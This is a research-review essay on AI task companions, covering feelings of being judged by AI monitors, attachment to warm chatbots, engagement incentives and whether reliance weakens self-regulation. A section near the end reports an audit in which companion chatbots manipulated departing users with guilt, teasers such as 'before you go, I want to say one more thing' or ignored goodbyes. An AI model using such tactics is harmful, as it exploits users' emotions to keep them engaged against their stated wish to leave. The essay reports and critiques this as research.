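Working with an AI also left developers solely responsible for errors. The one who avoided AI said of generated code that "if it doesn't work it's all on me". Others wanted a person with more expertise to check important work. With an AI, these developers may stop fearing that a colleague is watching and instead fear missing a bug that colleagues will eventually see.

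The sample is small and fairly uniform. All the participants worked in the United States, 11 were men, and all but two were under 30. Most were early in their careers, when people may worry more about their reputation. Six had diagnosed themselves with ADHD, although everyone also had to pass a screening questionnaire. The researchers did not measure how much anyone produced.

The AI tools were also mostly the coding assistants Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, so a developer may feel calmer working with one because it has just done the difficult part. A companion that does none of the work, like Blossom, would not offer that relief.

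### Does it matter whether a person is listening?

Well before today's chatbots, researchers were studying whether people relax in front of machines. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues tested this with a virtual interviewer, an animated woman who nodded, smiled and asked about things like sleep. They told some participants that a computer controlled her, and others that a person in another room was watching them and choosing her replies. Whatever they told the participant, a person controlled her in some sessions and software did in the rest.

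Participants who believed a computer controlled the interviewer were less afraid of negative judgement than those who believed a person did, scoring 16.5 on a questionnaire compared with 18.6. They also made less effort to give a good impression. The paper gives the difference in fear as 0.75 standard deviations, but its averages and standard errors imply only about 0.4. Whether a person was really operating the interviewer made no significant difference to either measure.

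The analysis left out people who didn't believe what the researchers had told them, so the benefit may depend on believing it. The benefit may also fade over time. Gratch and colleagues cite research by Vardoulakis in which people who talked to a virtual human tried harder to look good as time went on, while people who used a text-based system tried less. If the same is true of task companions, one with a face could become less relaxing the longer someone uses it.

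Human-like behaviour can make people feel judged even when they know they are dealing with an AI. In *It Felt a Bit Eerie* (2026), people wrote with an AI agent that made suggestions as they worked. When its appearance and timing were more human-like, participants described constantly feeling watched and judged, and some became reluctant to write in their usual way. Others enjoyed the social side. Respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) also knew they were talking to an AI, but they rated it as impartial and found the conversation relaxed. Unlike an interviewer, a writing partner sees sentences that people would have deleted before sharing their work.

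### Why studies of tracking disagree

A task companion may watch someone all day, much longer than an interview lasts. *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) examined whether people would accept that kind of tracking at work. In one of its five experiments, 117 students chose between two versions of an app that would track them during a test. About 79% chose the version run entirely by an algorithm over the one that involved a human analyst.

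In another experiment, 215 business students considered two job offers from companies whose badges tracked employees' social interactions. They rated their likelihood of accepting at 3.5 out of 7 if an algorithm analysed the data and 2.7 if a person did. They also expected less negative judgement and more autonomy (a sense of choosing their own actions) under the algorithm.

Most participants were choosing between monitoring by an algorithm and monitoring by a person, and would rather have avoided both. When Raveendhran and Fast included a workplace without monitoring, 82% of people liked that situation, compared with 47% when an algorithm monitored them and about 41% when a person did. In an experiment with a smartwatch, people expected to feel judged either way, with average ratings of 5.3 out of 7 for an algorithm and 5.8 for a person. Using an algorithm instead of a person therefore seems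 to reduce the feeling of being judged only slightly.

Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, found by contrast that people felt less autonomous when an algorithm monitored them than when a person did. In two experiments, groups of students on a video call thought up theme parks while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" monitored them. The feed was actually an account the researchers had created. After three minutes, the monitor told every group that they weren't producing enough ideas. Each student then spent five minutes alone inventing attractions for their park.

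In the first experiment, students monitored by the supposed AI came up with 6.1 attractions on average, compared with 8.4 for those monitored by a person. They were also more likely to criticise the monitoring afterwards (31% versus 7%). In the second experiment, both monitors stayed on the call without video and sent the same written message, to make the two conditions more alike. The gap in attractions narrowed (6.2 versus 7.7), and students felt less autonomy under the AI.

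Schlund and Zitek interpret the lower output as resistance to the AI. But the students' lower sense of autonomy did not statistically explain why they had fewer ideas. Neither experiment included students who worked unmonitored, so the difference may instead have arisen because the research assistant made students try harder.

The purpose of the tracking may explain part of the disagreement. Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine a call-centre job in which an algorithm or a person would analyse some of their calls. When the analysis would be used to evaluate them, people expected less autonomy under an algorithm than under a person (2.5 versus 2.9 out of 7). When it would only be used to help them develop, the difference was not significant (3.2 versus 3.0).

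The researchers give the example of a smartwatch that fails to count a bike ride as exercise. Someone using the watch to reach a personal goal can ignore the mistake, but someone who needs the total for an insurance discount can't.

The purpose of the tracking can't be the whole explanation, though. In a similar comparison by Raveendhran and Fast, 1,101 employed adults were more accepting of tracking that only provided feedback, but they still preferred an algorithm to a person when the company would use the data to make decisions. They also preferred the algorithm whether or not they could refuse the tracking. Neither team compared chosen and imposed tracking in the same experiment, so the effect of having a choice is still uncertain.

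People's reactions may also depend on what they expect the observer to get wrong. A badge that records whom someone talks to invites colleagues to judge that person's social life, and a machine may seem less likely to do so. But a machine that counts ideas might mistake thinking for idleness. One of the students Schlund and Zitek studied complained that the AI monitor "went off" while people were just trying to think.

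Research on online workers is consistent with this. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) is a three-round survey of 435 European crowdworkers, who do small paid jobs online. The survey linked surveillance to less trust, a lower sense of fairness and more concern about privacy, especially where the surveillance took behaviour out of context. ViBe's students made a similar complaint when the course platform treated drinking water or taking notes as distraction.

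Two other studies suggest that people may object less to a monitor they have experienced. *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025) tested an AI co-host that joined online meetings and announced that it would observe the conversation. In interviews, participants reported no negative feelings about its presence. One guessed that a critical answer would lead it to message the human host, but felt only "maybe 10%" uneasy. However, the co-host asked participants what they thought of the meeting, which is less threatening than having their own work rated.

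*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a 2024 field experiment on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Workers' performance, motivation and sense of fairness did not differ significantly between AI and human managers. But in a survey from the same study, people strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. Most of the tracking experiments asked people to imagine a job, so their answers may not reliably predict how people would react after a week of being tracked.

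### Does comfort come at the cost of effort?

A colleague's presence may motivate people partly because they care what the colleague thinks. If so, an AI that removes the fear of judgement could also lead them to work less hard. Participants in the bricklaying experiment were divided over this trade-off.

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) tested how people work when they expect an AI to grade them. They paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 pictures, with a $1 bonus for each caption ranked in the top 30%. About half knew that ChatGPT would grade the captions, and the rest knew that a person would.

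| | ChatGPT as grader | Person as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Average caption length | 251 characters | 229 characters |
| Average time per caption | 85 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| Quality score from ChatGPT (out of 9) | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Quality score from human graders (out of 9) | 5.07 | 4.97 |

ChatGPT and the human graders both scored every caption, regardless of which grader the worker expected. The workers who expected ChatGPT wrote more in less time and pasted in text about twice as often, which suggests that more of them were using outside tools. For captions of the same length, both kinds of grader scored these workers' captions 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations lower.

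But without the adjustment for length, the human graders slightly preferred the captions written for an AI. The adjustment is also questionable, because the choice of grader affected how much people wrote. The experiment is better evidence that people work differently for an AI than that they work worse.

Workers also said they felt happier about a high score from a person than from ChatGPT (4.4 versus 4.1 out of 5), so an AI grader may reduce the reward of approval as well as the fear of criticism. Almog and colleagues cite an experiment by Corgnet's group in which algorithms replaced co-workers. This affected people's performance by reducing the social pressure that had been an important reason for their effort.

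These experiments involved paid work or a critical monitor, and ChatGPT graded the captions only after people had written them. By contrast, someone who chooses a task companion for their own essay already wants to finish it, so the companion may reduce their effort less.

If company helps people work through the pressure of being judged, people who aren't especially anxious should get less done beside an AI than beside a person. The difference should be greatest on easy, dull tasks, where an audience helps most according to theories of evaluation apprehension. Someone who happily does their filing beside a friend could get less done if they switched to an AI.

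If fear of being judged mainly gets in the way, anxious people should do better beside an AI than beside a person, especially on hard tasks that need their full attention. They may also be more willing to start. The developer who couldn't bring himself to ask his teammates would probably work alone if he didn't use an AI, so one that put only a little pressure on him could be an improvement.

Both predictions could be right, since they concern different people and tasks, but none of these experiments compared how much anxious and non-anxious people got done. Kang and Gratch's *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants' verbal self-disclosure* offers some related evidence from interviews about how socially anxious people talk about themselves to virtual humans. Talking more openly doesn't necessarily mean working better, though it could help someone admit to a companion that they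 are stuck.

The relief may also end when the work reaches other people. *AI-Assisted Speaking Practice and Human-Directed Communicative Readiness* argues that practising with an AI may feel less threatening to language learners, but that they can still expect to be anxious when speaking to people who will grade them. Similarly, a developer who feels calm while writing code with an AI may dread the meeting where colleagues review it.

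Company may also motivate people without making them afraid. The developer who works in coffee shops said he just feels that the people around him are "doing something too". If that sense of shared activity is enough, a companion could keep people going without seeming to evaluate them. However, the companion would have to be convincing, and an AI has no work of its own to finish.

### Feeling unjudged and being unjudged

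In some of the virtual interviews, participants believed they were talking only to a computer, but a person was listening. This belief was enough to make them more comfortable.

A task companion can create a similar gap without anyone lying. A developer might ask an AI the basic questions they are ashamed to ask colleagues. If the employer can read the conversation, a manager could later find those questions and judge the developer for them, even if the AI never did.

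Raveendhran and Fast did not test whether people would still prefer an algorithm if their supervisor would eventually see the data. They suggest that people might object more then, or might not mind as long as the supervisor wasn't regularly involved. They also warn that people who feel less judged may accept more intrusive tracking without considering where the data goes.

People change their behaviour when they know someone will see a record of it. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers did a task with recommendations from an AI. They followed fewer of the recommendations when an evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, and their performance fell. This happened even though the workers knew the evaluators had instructions to consider only how accurate the workers were likely to be.

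Their caution had some basis, since workers who evaluated others penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer. People might similarly avoid asking a companion for help, or admitting to a wasted morning, if a manager could read about it.

The same problem can arise at home, where a child who feels comfortable with the Chinese homework website may still have to explain its report to a parent.

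## Does a feeling of companionship keep people using these systems?

Some participants in the INA trial called the program a mate or a personal manager after a week with it. That feeling could help people keep working, or just keep them using the product. In a large randomised trial, a warm chatbot made people more attached to it over four weeks, even as they found it less engaging. There is less evidence that attachment leads people to keep using an AI by choice, and very little of it concerns task companions.

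### How a tool becomes a companion

A simple study timer rings after 25 minutes. If it also shows a message of congratulations, the student may look forward to finishing the next 25. A question about the essay that was going badly yesterday may make them feel known. A name and a sense of humour make it easier to think of the timer as someone. A virtual pet that goes hungry when the student skips a session gives them a reason to come back that is unrelated to the essay.

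These features should raise task engagement if the student has to work to earn praise or feed the pet. If chatting or opening the app earns the same reward, they may raise only engagement with the app. That seems to have happened with the chatbot coach in the Bloom fitness trial.

Users can also turn a tool into a companion. One person interviewed for *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) created an AI character to help with a new job in healthcare. They talked every day, the conversation drifted away from work, and "then it just kept going". In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people who already had AI companions spent a month with a generic chatbot. From the third week, they responded to it more as they did to their own companions.

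Warmth is the best-tested of these features. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They controlled its warmth with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity. They randomly assigned people to five versions, ranging from a cold, formal one to one that joked, expressed emotion and showed a personal interest in the user.

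In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and liked the cold ones more than they had at first. On average, they found the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones.

Attachment moved in the opposite direction. People felt sadder when conversations with the warm versions ended (by 6 points), and this grew over the month, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. They also saw the warm versions as more of a friend and less of a tool (by 14 points), and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future (by 6 points). Most of these effects were strongest with a moderately warm version, and the warmest one put some people off.

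Kirk and colleagues compare this to dependence, in which people want something more while liking it less. About 23% of participants showed that pattern. They estimate that one more person developed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one.

The researchers gave some participants a chatbot that could draw on their earlier conversations. These participants noticed its memory and saw it as slightly more of a friend (by 3 points), but didn't find it more likeable or engaging.

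The researchers assigned warmth and memory at random, so these effects are causal. But the study also fixed how often people talked to the chatbot, so it measured their feelings and intentions rather than whether they would have used it in their own time. The conversations were about personal matters or UK politics, and a companion has fewer chances to show warmth while someone is doing their taxes.

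The trial did not test praise separately. The closest evidence comes from the NAO study robot. Goal reminders made students significantly more willing to use the robot again, but encouragement did not. Cho and colleagues also found that students who saw NAO as a social being were more satisfied with it, but that is a correlation.

### A pet on a water bottle

In *FocusBuddy*, Ouf and Hussein (2026) tested a virtual cat that needs looking after. It appears on a tiny display on a fabric water bottle sleeve and is controlled by timers and sensors, without AI. The device is unrelated to Focus Buddy, the check-in companion.

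The cat gets hungry 30 minutes after the user's last drink and bored after an hour without movement. It gets dirty when the bottle is empty, and uncomfortable when the room is dark, loud or cold. Users look after the cat by drinking, walking with the bottle, refilling it or adjusting the room. This earns points, and ignoring a prompt loses them. If the points reach zero, the cat dies. Users can also skip a prompt for a small penalty.

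The first design was a toy bear that would sit on the desk and prompt people to focus, but testers thought it looked unprofessional. The final version encourages healthy habits during desk work and is not meant to improve concentration.

Twenty undergraduates used it for two weeks during their normal coursework. By their own estimates, the median student went from drinking 3 cups of water a day to 4, and from taking 2 movement breaks to 4. Their longest stretch of sitting fell from 162.5 minutes to 90. All three changes were statistically significant.

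The study had no comparison group, though, so a plain reminder might have worked as well. Students also estimated their old and new habits in the same questionnaire at the end, when they knew what the device was for. The two students who used the device least reported no improvement. That would fit a real benefit, but students who were already changing their habits may also have found the device more rewarding and so used it more.

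Nobody paid the students or required them to use the device, so their use is some evidence of its appeal. Only six used it on ten or more of the 14 days, and seven used it on five or fewer. On average, they rated their intention to keep using it at 3.4 out of 5.

The cat's needs motivated some students and upset others. One said, "I was helping it by helping myself". Another took breaks mostly out of guilt, and noticed that one missed prompt harmed the cat more visibly than one good action helped it. A third saw the sad cat as a reprimand on stressful days, avoided looking at it, and engaged less with the product as a result. Others felt nothing for the cat, and one of them wanted an ordinary configurable timer.

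Eight of the 20 students complained that prompts arrived while they were concentrating, which was the most common complaint. One prompt came during a presentation, and another a few minutes into an online meeting. Students could press skip, but this made the cat sad, which one student said "made a ten-minute delay feel like a penalty rather than a useful option". Students asked for a snooze button that doesn't harm the cat, quiet hours, and a deadline mode that groups prompts together. Ouf and Hussein call these requests "near-unanimous", which is an overstatement given that only eight students complained about the interruptions.

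Better timing may be enough to fix this. One student ignored two prompts while working through a difficult problem, then got up and refilled the bottle when a third arrived just after they had solved it. The device can't yet time its prompts this way, though Ouf and Hussein think its existing sensors could roughly detect focused work and meetings.

### When the novelty wears off

Two weeks is too short to tell whether people would stay fond of the cat. According to research reviewed in *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026), people often abandon self-tracking devices once the novelty fades or recording becomes a burden, and the benefits of goal-setting and feedback often taper off too. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) describes a similar dip or change in engagement with robots, but notes that much of this research predates robots that can converse using modern AI. A companion that says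 something new every day might stay interesting longer.

Familiarity has some advantages. In *Participant Perceptions of a Robotic Coach Conducting Positive Psychology Exercises* (2022), one person understood the exercises better as the sessions went on. Another felt better prepared but reflected less, because they could predict what the robot would do. Predictability may be less of a problem for a task companion than for a wellbeing coach, since the user is supposed to be focusing on something else.

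Use can also fall for reasons unrelated to novelty. In *Understanding Factors that Shape Children's Long Term Engagement*, Cagiltay, White and colleagues (2022) put a robot that comments on popular-science books in the homes of 14 families for four weeks. The children's use of the robot depended on holidays, visitors, their parents' involvement and their own interests.

The best test of whether a companion is habit-forming is *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025). It randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Both groups got reminders, and bonuses for taking part on more days. Four weeks after the study ended, 22% of the chatbot group had kept chatting, while 62% of the word-game group had kept playing.

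Companionship was therefore less habit-forming than a popular daily puzzle, at least for people who had not sought it out. The researchers had asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive, which may have limited how close they felt to it. A daily puzzle is also a demanding comparison, because it offers something new each day and takes only a few minutes.

People who choose a companion for themselves may behave differently. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with fictional characters and other personas, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of these, 108 had stopped using it. People who had made it a bigger part of their daily lives were more likely to continue. Those who named companionship as their main reason for using it were no more likely to continue than anyone else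 (odds ratio 1.03, confidence interval 0.81 to 1.31).

Using a chatbot for companionship predicted more intensive use a year later, including among the 331 people who had continued. Among those 331, the number who described their chatbots in companionable terms rose from 173 to 217, so the feeling of companionship may be as much a result of regular use as a cause of it. These are correlations, and 63% of the original group did not answer the second survey. The heaviest users were less likely to answer it, so the true share who stopped could be quite different.

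### Heavy use, disclosure and well-being

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers work at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

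People spent an average of 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the expressive one. Because people were randomly assigned, these differences are causal, but speaking and typing take different amounts of time, so the gap between text and voice may have little to do with companionship. The two voices make a fairer comparison, and the expressive one added about 36 seconds a day. Personal topics added only about 12 seconds compared with impersonal ones.

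The study's more worrying results are correlational. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels on these measures. Heavy use could have caused this, or people whose month was going badly could have talked to ChatGPT more. All the participants had a chatbot, so the study also can't show whether using one made people more or less lonely overall.

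The researchers found that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who used the system for the same amount of time. This comparison is not purely causal either, because voice affected how long people talked, and matching people on time can therefore make the groups differ in other ways.

Longer use was more strongly linked to emotional dependence among people given impersonal topics than among those who chose their own. Dependence was low overall, averaging 1.45 out of 5 after the first week, but the stronger link is a reason not to assume that a companion is safe because it only discusses work.

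What people tell a companion may matter as well as how long they use it. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users, 237 of whom also shared their chats. Only 12% of users gave companionship as their main reason for using the platform, but 51% described their chatbots with words like "friend" or "partner". The study has since been published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (August 2026).

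More intensive users reported higher well-being (β = 0.27), while people who used the systems mainly for companionship reported lower well-being (β = −0.48). The link between companionship use and lower well-being was stronger among people who disclosed more about themselves (interaction β = −0.38, p = .002). Disclosure made no significant difference to this link when the researchers identified companionship use from people's descriptions instead of their stated reason (p = .185).

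In human relationships, disclosure usually goes with closeness and well-being. Zhang and her co-author Dora Zhao suggested to Stanford University (2026) that chatbots differ because they can't share personal information in return. But the survey covered a single point in time, and unhappy people may have more painful things to disclose. That explanation is plausible because 61% of the most revealing conversations involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts.

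In the one-year follow-up, people who used Character.AI more spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Both associations were small, and the researchers measured all three in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first.

None of these studies followed people who tell an AI companion every morning why they couldn't face their work. Such people may disclose far more than a student who only says which chapter comes next.

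### Who gains from continued use?

A companion app sold by subscription earns the most from people who improve enough to credit the app but still need it. If a student can start studying on time without the companion after three months, the student cancels, and the company loses a customer because its product worked. Driving instructors also lose pupils who succeed, but they charge by the lesson and expect pupils to leave.

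A companion app funded by advertising earns more the longer people use it. A subscription business has to pay for the computing power that long conversations use, and those conversations don't necessarily bring in more money. It may therefore care more about whether people feel attached enough to renew than about how long they talk.

Continued use isn't necessarily a bad sign. Someone with ADHD may benefit from outside structure for life, much as a short-sighted person benefits from glasses, and a companion that people abandon after three days can't help them. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (2026), a study of social robots for autistic children, accepts that there can be no benefit without engagement, but warns that researchers who treat engagement as proof of benefit will tend to overestimate what a robot achieves. A company that judges its focus app by daily use could make the same mistake.

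A company can also build a product that fosters attachment without intending to. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically train models on people's reactions to single conversations, where warmth is most appealing. They rated 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found newer ones were warmer. The typical 2025 model was fairly close to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment in their trial. A task companion built on such a model could be just as warm unless its designers make it less so.

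*AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026), a September report from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category". On that view, a general assistant or a study app can create the same risks as Replika. The report asks companies to resist incentives to maximise engagement, but treats the overall effect of AI companions as an open question. It came from a workshop that Stanford organised with Anthropic. OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI also took part, so companies with a commercial interest contributed to the discussion.

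Some companion apps already try to keep people from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o pose as a user, exchange four messages with a chatbot and say goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. They classified a reply to the goodbye as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something they would miss, or ignored the goodbye.

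| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Carried advertising |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras. This fits the idea that business models matter, but six apps are too few to show it, and Chai had the lowest rate of the other five even though it carried advertising. The audit also can't show that the companies planned these replies. Some may come from characters that users wrote, or from a model imitating clingy people in fiction.

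The tactics do keep people talking, at least briefly. In a randomised experiment, 1,161 people chatted with an AI for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Those who got an ordinary farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average, while those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds. Curiosity helped explain why they stayed, but enjoyment did not. In a sample of conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, 75% of people repeated that they wanted to leave.

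In a later experiment, people said they were more likely to give up the app after needy or controlling replies, but not after the "one more thing" line. That line was the most effective tactic, and people didn't seem to hold it against the company. De Freitas and colleagues showed that a chatbot can delay a goodbye, but they did not measure whether anyone came back the next day.

They did not audit any task companions, and none of the studies of task companions described so far looked for these tactics or reported them. The tactics could also be harder to recognise in a task companion. A study companion that asks a student to do one more page before leaving may be helping them finish or keeping them in the app. An audit would have to check whether the student then writes the page or goes on talking to the companion.

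## How could relying on an AI weaken a person's self-regulation?

An AI companion that people are reluctant to stop using could also make them less able to work alone. Choi and colleagues warn that people who see INA, their screen-monitoring assistant, as a social being may grow attached to it or over-rely on it for self-regulation. The researchers did not measure attachment or over-reliance. Each person used INA for only a week, and the researchers say its long-term effects have not been studied.

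Relying on an AI could weaken self-regulation in at least four ways. People might try less hard because they have a helper, or depend on prompts instead of forming habits. They might also lose interest in work that the AI monitors and rewards, or credit the AI for their success and trust themselves less. The evidence comes from studies of romantic partners and reminder apps and from older laboratory experiments, not from studies of AI companions. When researchers repeated the experiment behind the best-known finding about helpers, they got the opposite result.

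INA's participants mostly reported the opposite of dependence. Ten of the 22 described benefits that carried over into life away from the computer, compared with eight for the simple reminder and two for the logging program. One participant got sidetracked less in daily life. Another went to bed earlier because INA had cut the time they wasted at night, but that benefit came from having INA on and might disappear if they stopped using it.

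In Choi and colleagues' account, INA detects when a user is about to follow an impulse and prompts a shift from fast, automatic reactions back to slow, deliberate control. This suggests that the ability most at risk is noticing one's own impulses, since someone who always has a program to detect them gets less practice. But INA's pop-ups block nothing, so the user still has to decide to close YouTube, and may even get more practice at that.

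### Leaving the effort to a helper

Someone whose partner throws out all the junk food in the house may stop trying to resist it. In *Outsourcing Self-Regulation* (2011), Gráinne Fitzsimons and Eli Finkel proposed that merely thinking about a partner's help can make people relax their own efforts.

In the first experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Got a Goal?*, 52 women each gave an example of how their partner helped with either their health goals or their career. Those who wrote about health then planned to spend less time and effort on it in the coming week, although they cared about it just as much.

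In another experiment, reported in Fitzsimons and Finkel's *Outsourcing Effort to Close Others*, 74 students could play word puzzles for up to seven minutes before an academic exercise. Those who had thought about how a partner helped with their studies played for longer, but only when the instructions warned that the puzzles would drain the energy they needed for the exercise. The researchers assumed that self-control uses up a limited supply of energy, an idea that has since done poorly in large replications.

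A third experiment involved 90 women. Among those who had thought about how their partner helped with their health, the women who planned to do the least for their health themselves were the most committed to the relationship. Fitzsimons and Finkel suggest that depending on someone gives people a reason to stay with them. Reliance on an AI and attachment to it could reinforce each other in the same way, but the experiment found only a correlation between planned effort and commitment.

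Fitzsimons later joined Briskin, Kopetz and colleagues in repeating the first experiment twice with much larger samples. They found the opposite both times, as reported in *For Better or for Worse?* Among 210 women, those who wrote about their partner's help with health scored 3.37 out of 5 for planned effort, compared with 2.94 for those who wrote about career help. Among another 337, the scores were 3.35 and 3.08. Both differences were significant, and the women who wrote about health also said they cared more about their health goals.

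Briskin and colleagues suggest that people may ease off and turn to another goal if help feels like progress, but may try harder if it makes the goal seem more important or achievable. A simpler explanation is that writing about health puts health in people's minds. Neither replication can rule this out, because neither included a group that thought about health without thinking about a partner.

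In the replications, the researchers excluded about a fifth of the people they recruited, mostly for not following instructions, and they excluded more people from the group given a tiring task first. That mainly undermines the comparison between tired and rested participants. A more important limit is that all the experiments in the article measured plans rather than behaviour.

*Outsourcing Self-Regulation* (Briskin, 2016), a master's thesis with the same title as the original article, did include a procrastination experiment with 316 people, but its abstract reports a reversal only for the two experiments on planned effort. A study from Taiwan, *誰來承包我的活？* (2021), gives the original idea some support. People who recalled friends helping them achieve a goal later invested less time and effort than people who recalled friends only hoping they would achieve it. The claim that helpers reduce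 effort is therefore unsettled, and the results from the largest samples are evidence against it.

Even if the effect is reliable, it might not apply to task companions. The partners in these experiments gave practical help, such as looking after the baby while the participant went to the gym. A task companion doesn't write any of a student's essay, so the main thing the student can leave to it is keeping track of their attention.

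In a closer parallel from memory research, Fitzsimons and Finkel cite work by Wegner's group in which romantic partners failed to retain information they relied on each other to remember. A student who knows that INA will object to YouTube might stop checking whether they have drifted off task. The parallel is plausible, but remembering a fact is quite different from noticing a lapse in concentration.

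### Prompts that don't become habits

A habit is an action that a cue triggers automatically, such as putting on a seat belt after getting into a car. People form habits by repeating an action in the same circumstances. Suppose a student wants to revise after breakfast, and an AI companion messages them at nine every morning. The student revises every day, but learns to start when the phone buzzes. If the messages stop, finishing breakfast may not prompt them to start.

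Stawarz, Cox and Blandford (2015), in *Beyond self-tracking and reminders*, ran a four-week study in which people had to submit a daily report about lunch (the task is described in Wicaksono, Hendley and Beale, 2019, *Investigating the impact of adding plan reminders on implementation intentions*). Reminders helped people repeat the task, but the groups that received them scored lowest on a questionnaire about how automatic it had become. Tying the task to an everyday event made it more automatic, while positive reinforcement had no benefit. Stawarz and colleagues also reviewed 115 habit apps and found that they concentrated on tracking and reminders and did not support event-based cues.

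Four weeks is a short time to study habits, which often take about two months to form. Reporting on lunch is also much easier than starting an essay. And a low automaticity score suggests that people would forget the task without reminders, but doesn't show that they did.

Interviews give a better idea of what happens when people stop using an app. *Don't Kick the Habit* (Renfree, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) reports interviews with 16 current or former users of Lift, a popular app for building habits. Each was tracking between 3 and 15 behaviours, such as exercise, prayer and personal hygiene. Most said Lift had helped them change some of these. They mainly credited reminders and streaks, which count the days in a row someone has done something. One had prayed every day for about 340 days and still found the streak motivating.

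All 16 people had stopped using the Lift app at some point, temporarily or for good, and several then let their new behaviours lapse. One said that "without that emotional leverage, I'll eat that chocolate biscuit". Renfree and colleagues conclude that the app had made people dependent on it instead of building habits. People often abandon such apps, so progress that depends on them is easily lost.

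It is hard to tell how much of the lapse came from losing Lift. People tended to stop using it when they changed jobs, moved house or had children, and any of these could disrupt an exercise routine. Sometimes the lapse came first. One user stopped opening the app because they were missing some of their goals and didn't want to face that, and then gave up the others too. The study also didn't compare these users with people who had tried to change without an app, and who might have given up sooner.

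Gardner (2024), in *What is habit and how can it be used*, suggests that forming a habit may be neither necessary nor sufficient for lasting change. For example, many people file a tax return every year without it becoming automatic. Researchers also know fairly little about what makes habits form, according to *What Makes a Habit?* (Bürgler, Milyavskaya and colleagues, 2026). The paper reanalyzes a six-month study of 254 people during the COVID-19 pandemic, in which some habits grew stronger and others weakened.

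The risk is probably greatest for companions that tell people when to start, because sitting down to work at the same time each day can become a habit in a way that deciding what the next paragraph should argue can't. INA nudges people after they drift off task, so its nudges are less likely to become the cue for starting work. With a robot like Blossom, pressing the start button could become the cue. The student would then have a habit of studying, but it would depend on having the robot.

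### Monitoring, rewards and lost interest

People may also come to see an activity they enjoyed as something they do because they are being watched or rewarded. Lepper and Greene reported this in nursery-school children in 1975. They told some children that a camera would monitor them during a new activity, and promised some a chance to play with attractive toys afterwards. When the children could later choose what to do in their classrooms, those who had expected monitoring showed less interest in the activity than those who had not. Expecting a reward also reduced interest.

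The effect of being watched seems to depend on the observer's purpose. In experiments that Enzle and Anderson published in 1993, people lost interest when they thought an observer was checking on or evaluating them, but not when they thought the observer was just curious. This fits self-determination theory, which holds that people stay interested in an activity when they feel that they chose it, that they are good at it and that it connects them to others.

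On that theory, two people using the same monitor could react differently. A student who chooses an intention and can ignore the pop-ups may still feel in charge, while one whose course requires a webcam and restarts the video probably won't. A companion that someone installs voluntarily could also start to feel controlling, for example if its reminders make them feel guilty. One Lift user switched off reminders because they arrived at bad times and led to self-criticism.

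There is less reason to think that praise weakens self-regulation. Renfree and colleagues cite a 1999 meta-analysis of 128 experiments by Deci, Koestner and Ryan to argue that streaks can reduce interest in the behaviour itself. The meta-analysis found that prizes and other tangible rewards reduced the time people later chose to spend on an activity, but positive feedback increased it by about a third of a standard deviation. This benefit tended to be smaller for children. INA's line of praise is more like positive feedback than a prize. A streak is harder to classify, because it tells people how they are doing but also gives them something to lose.

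The person also has to have some interest in the task to lose. Constant supervision could do more harm to a child who likes drawing, or a student who chose a subject out of curiosity, than to someone doing laundry or filing receipts.

### Giving the AI the credit

A person who finishes an essay with an AI companion could conclude that they are capable of finishing essays, or that the companion works. If they draw only the second conclusion, they may expect to fail alone and avoid trying. Even if their ability had not changed, they would then miss the experience that could have proved them wrong.

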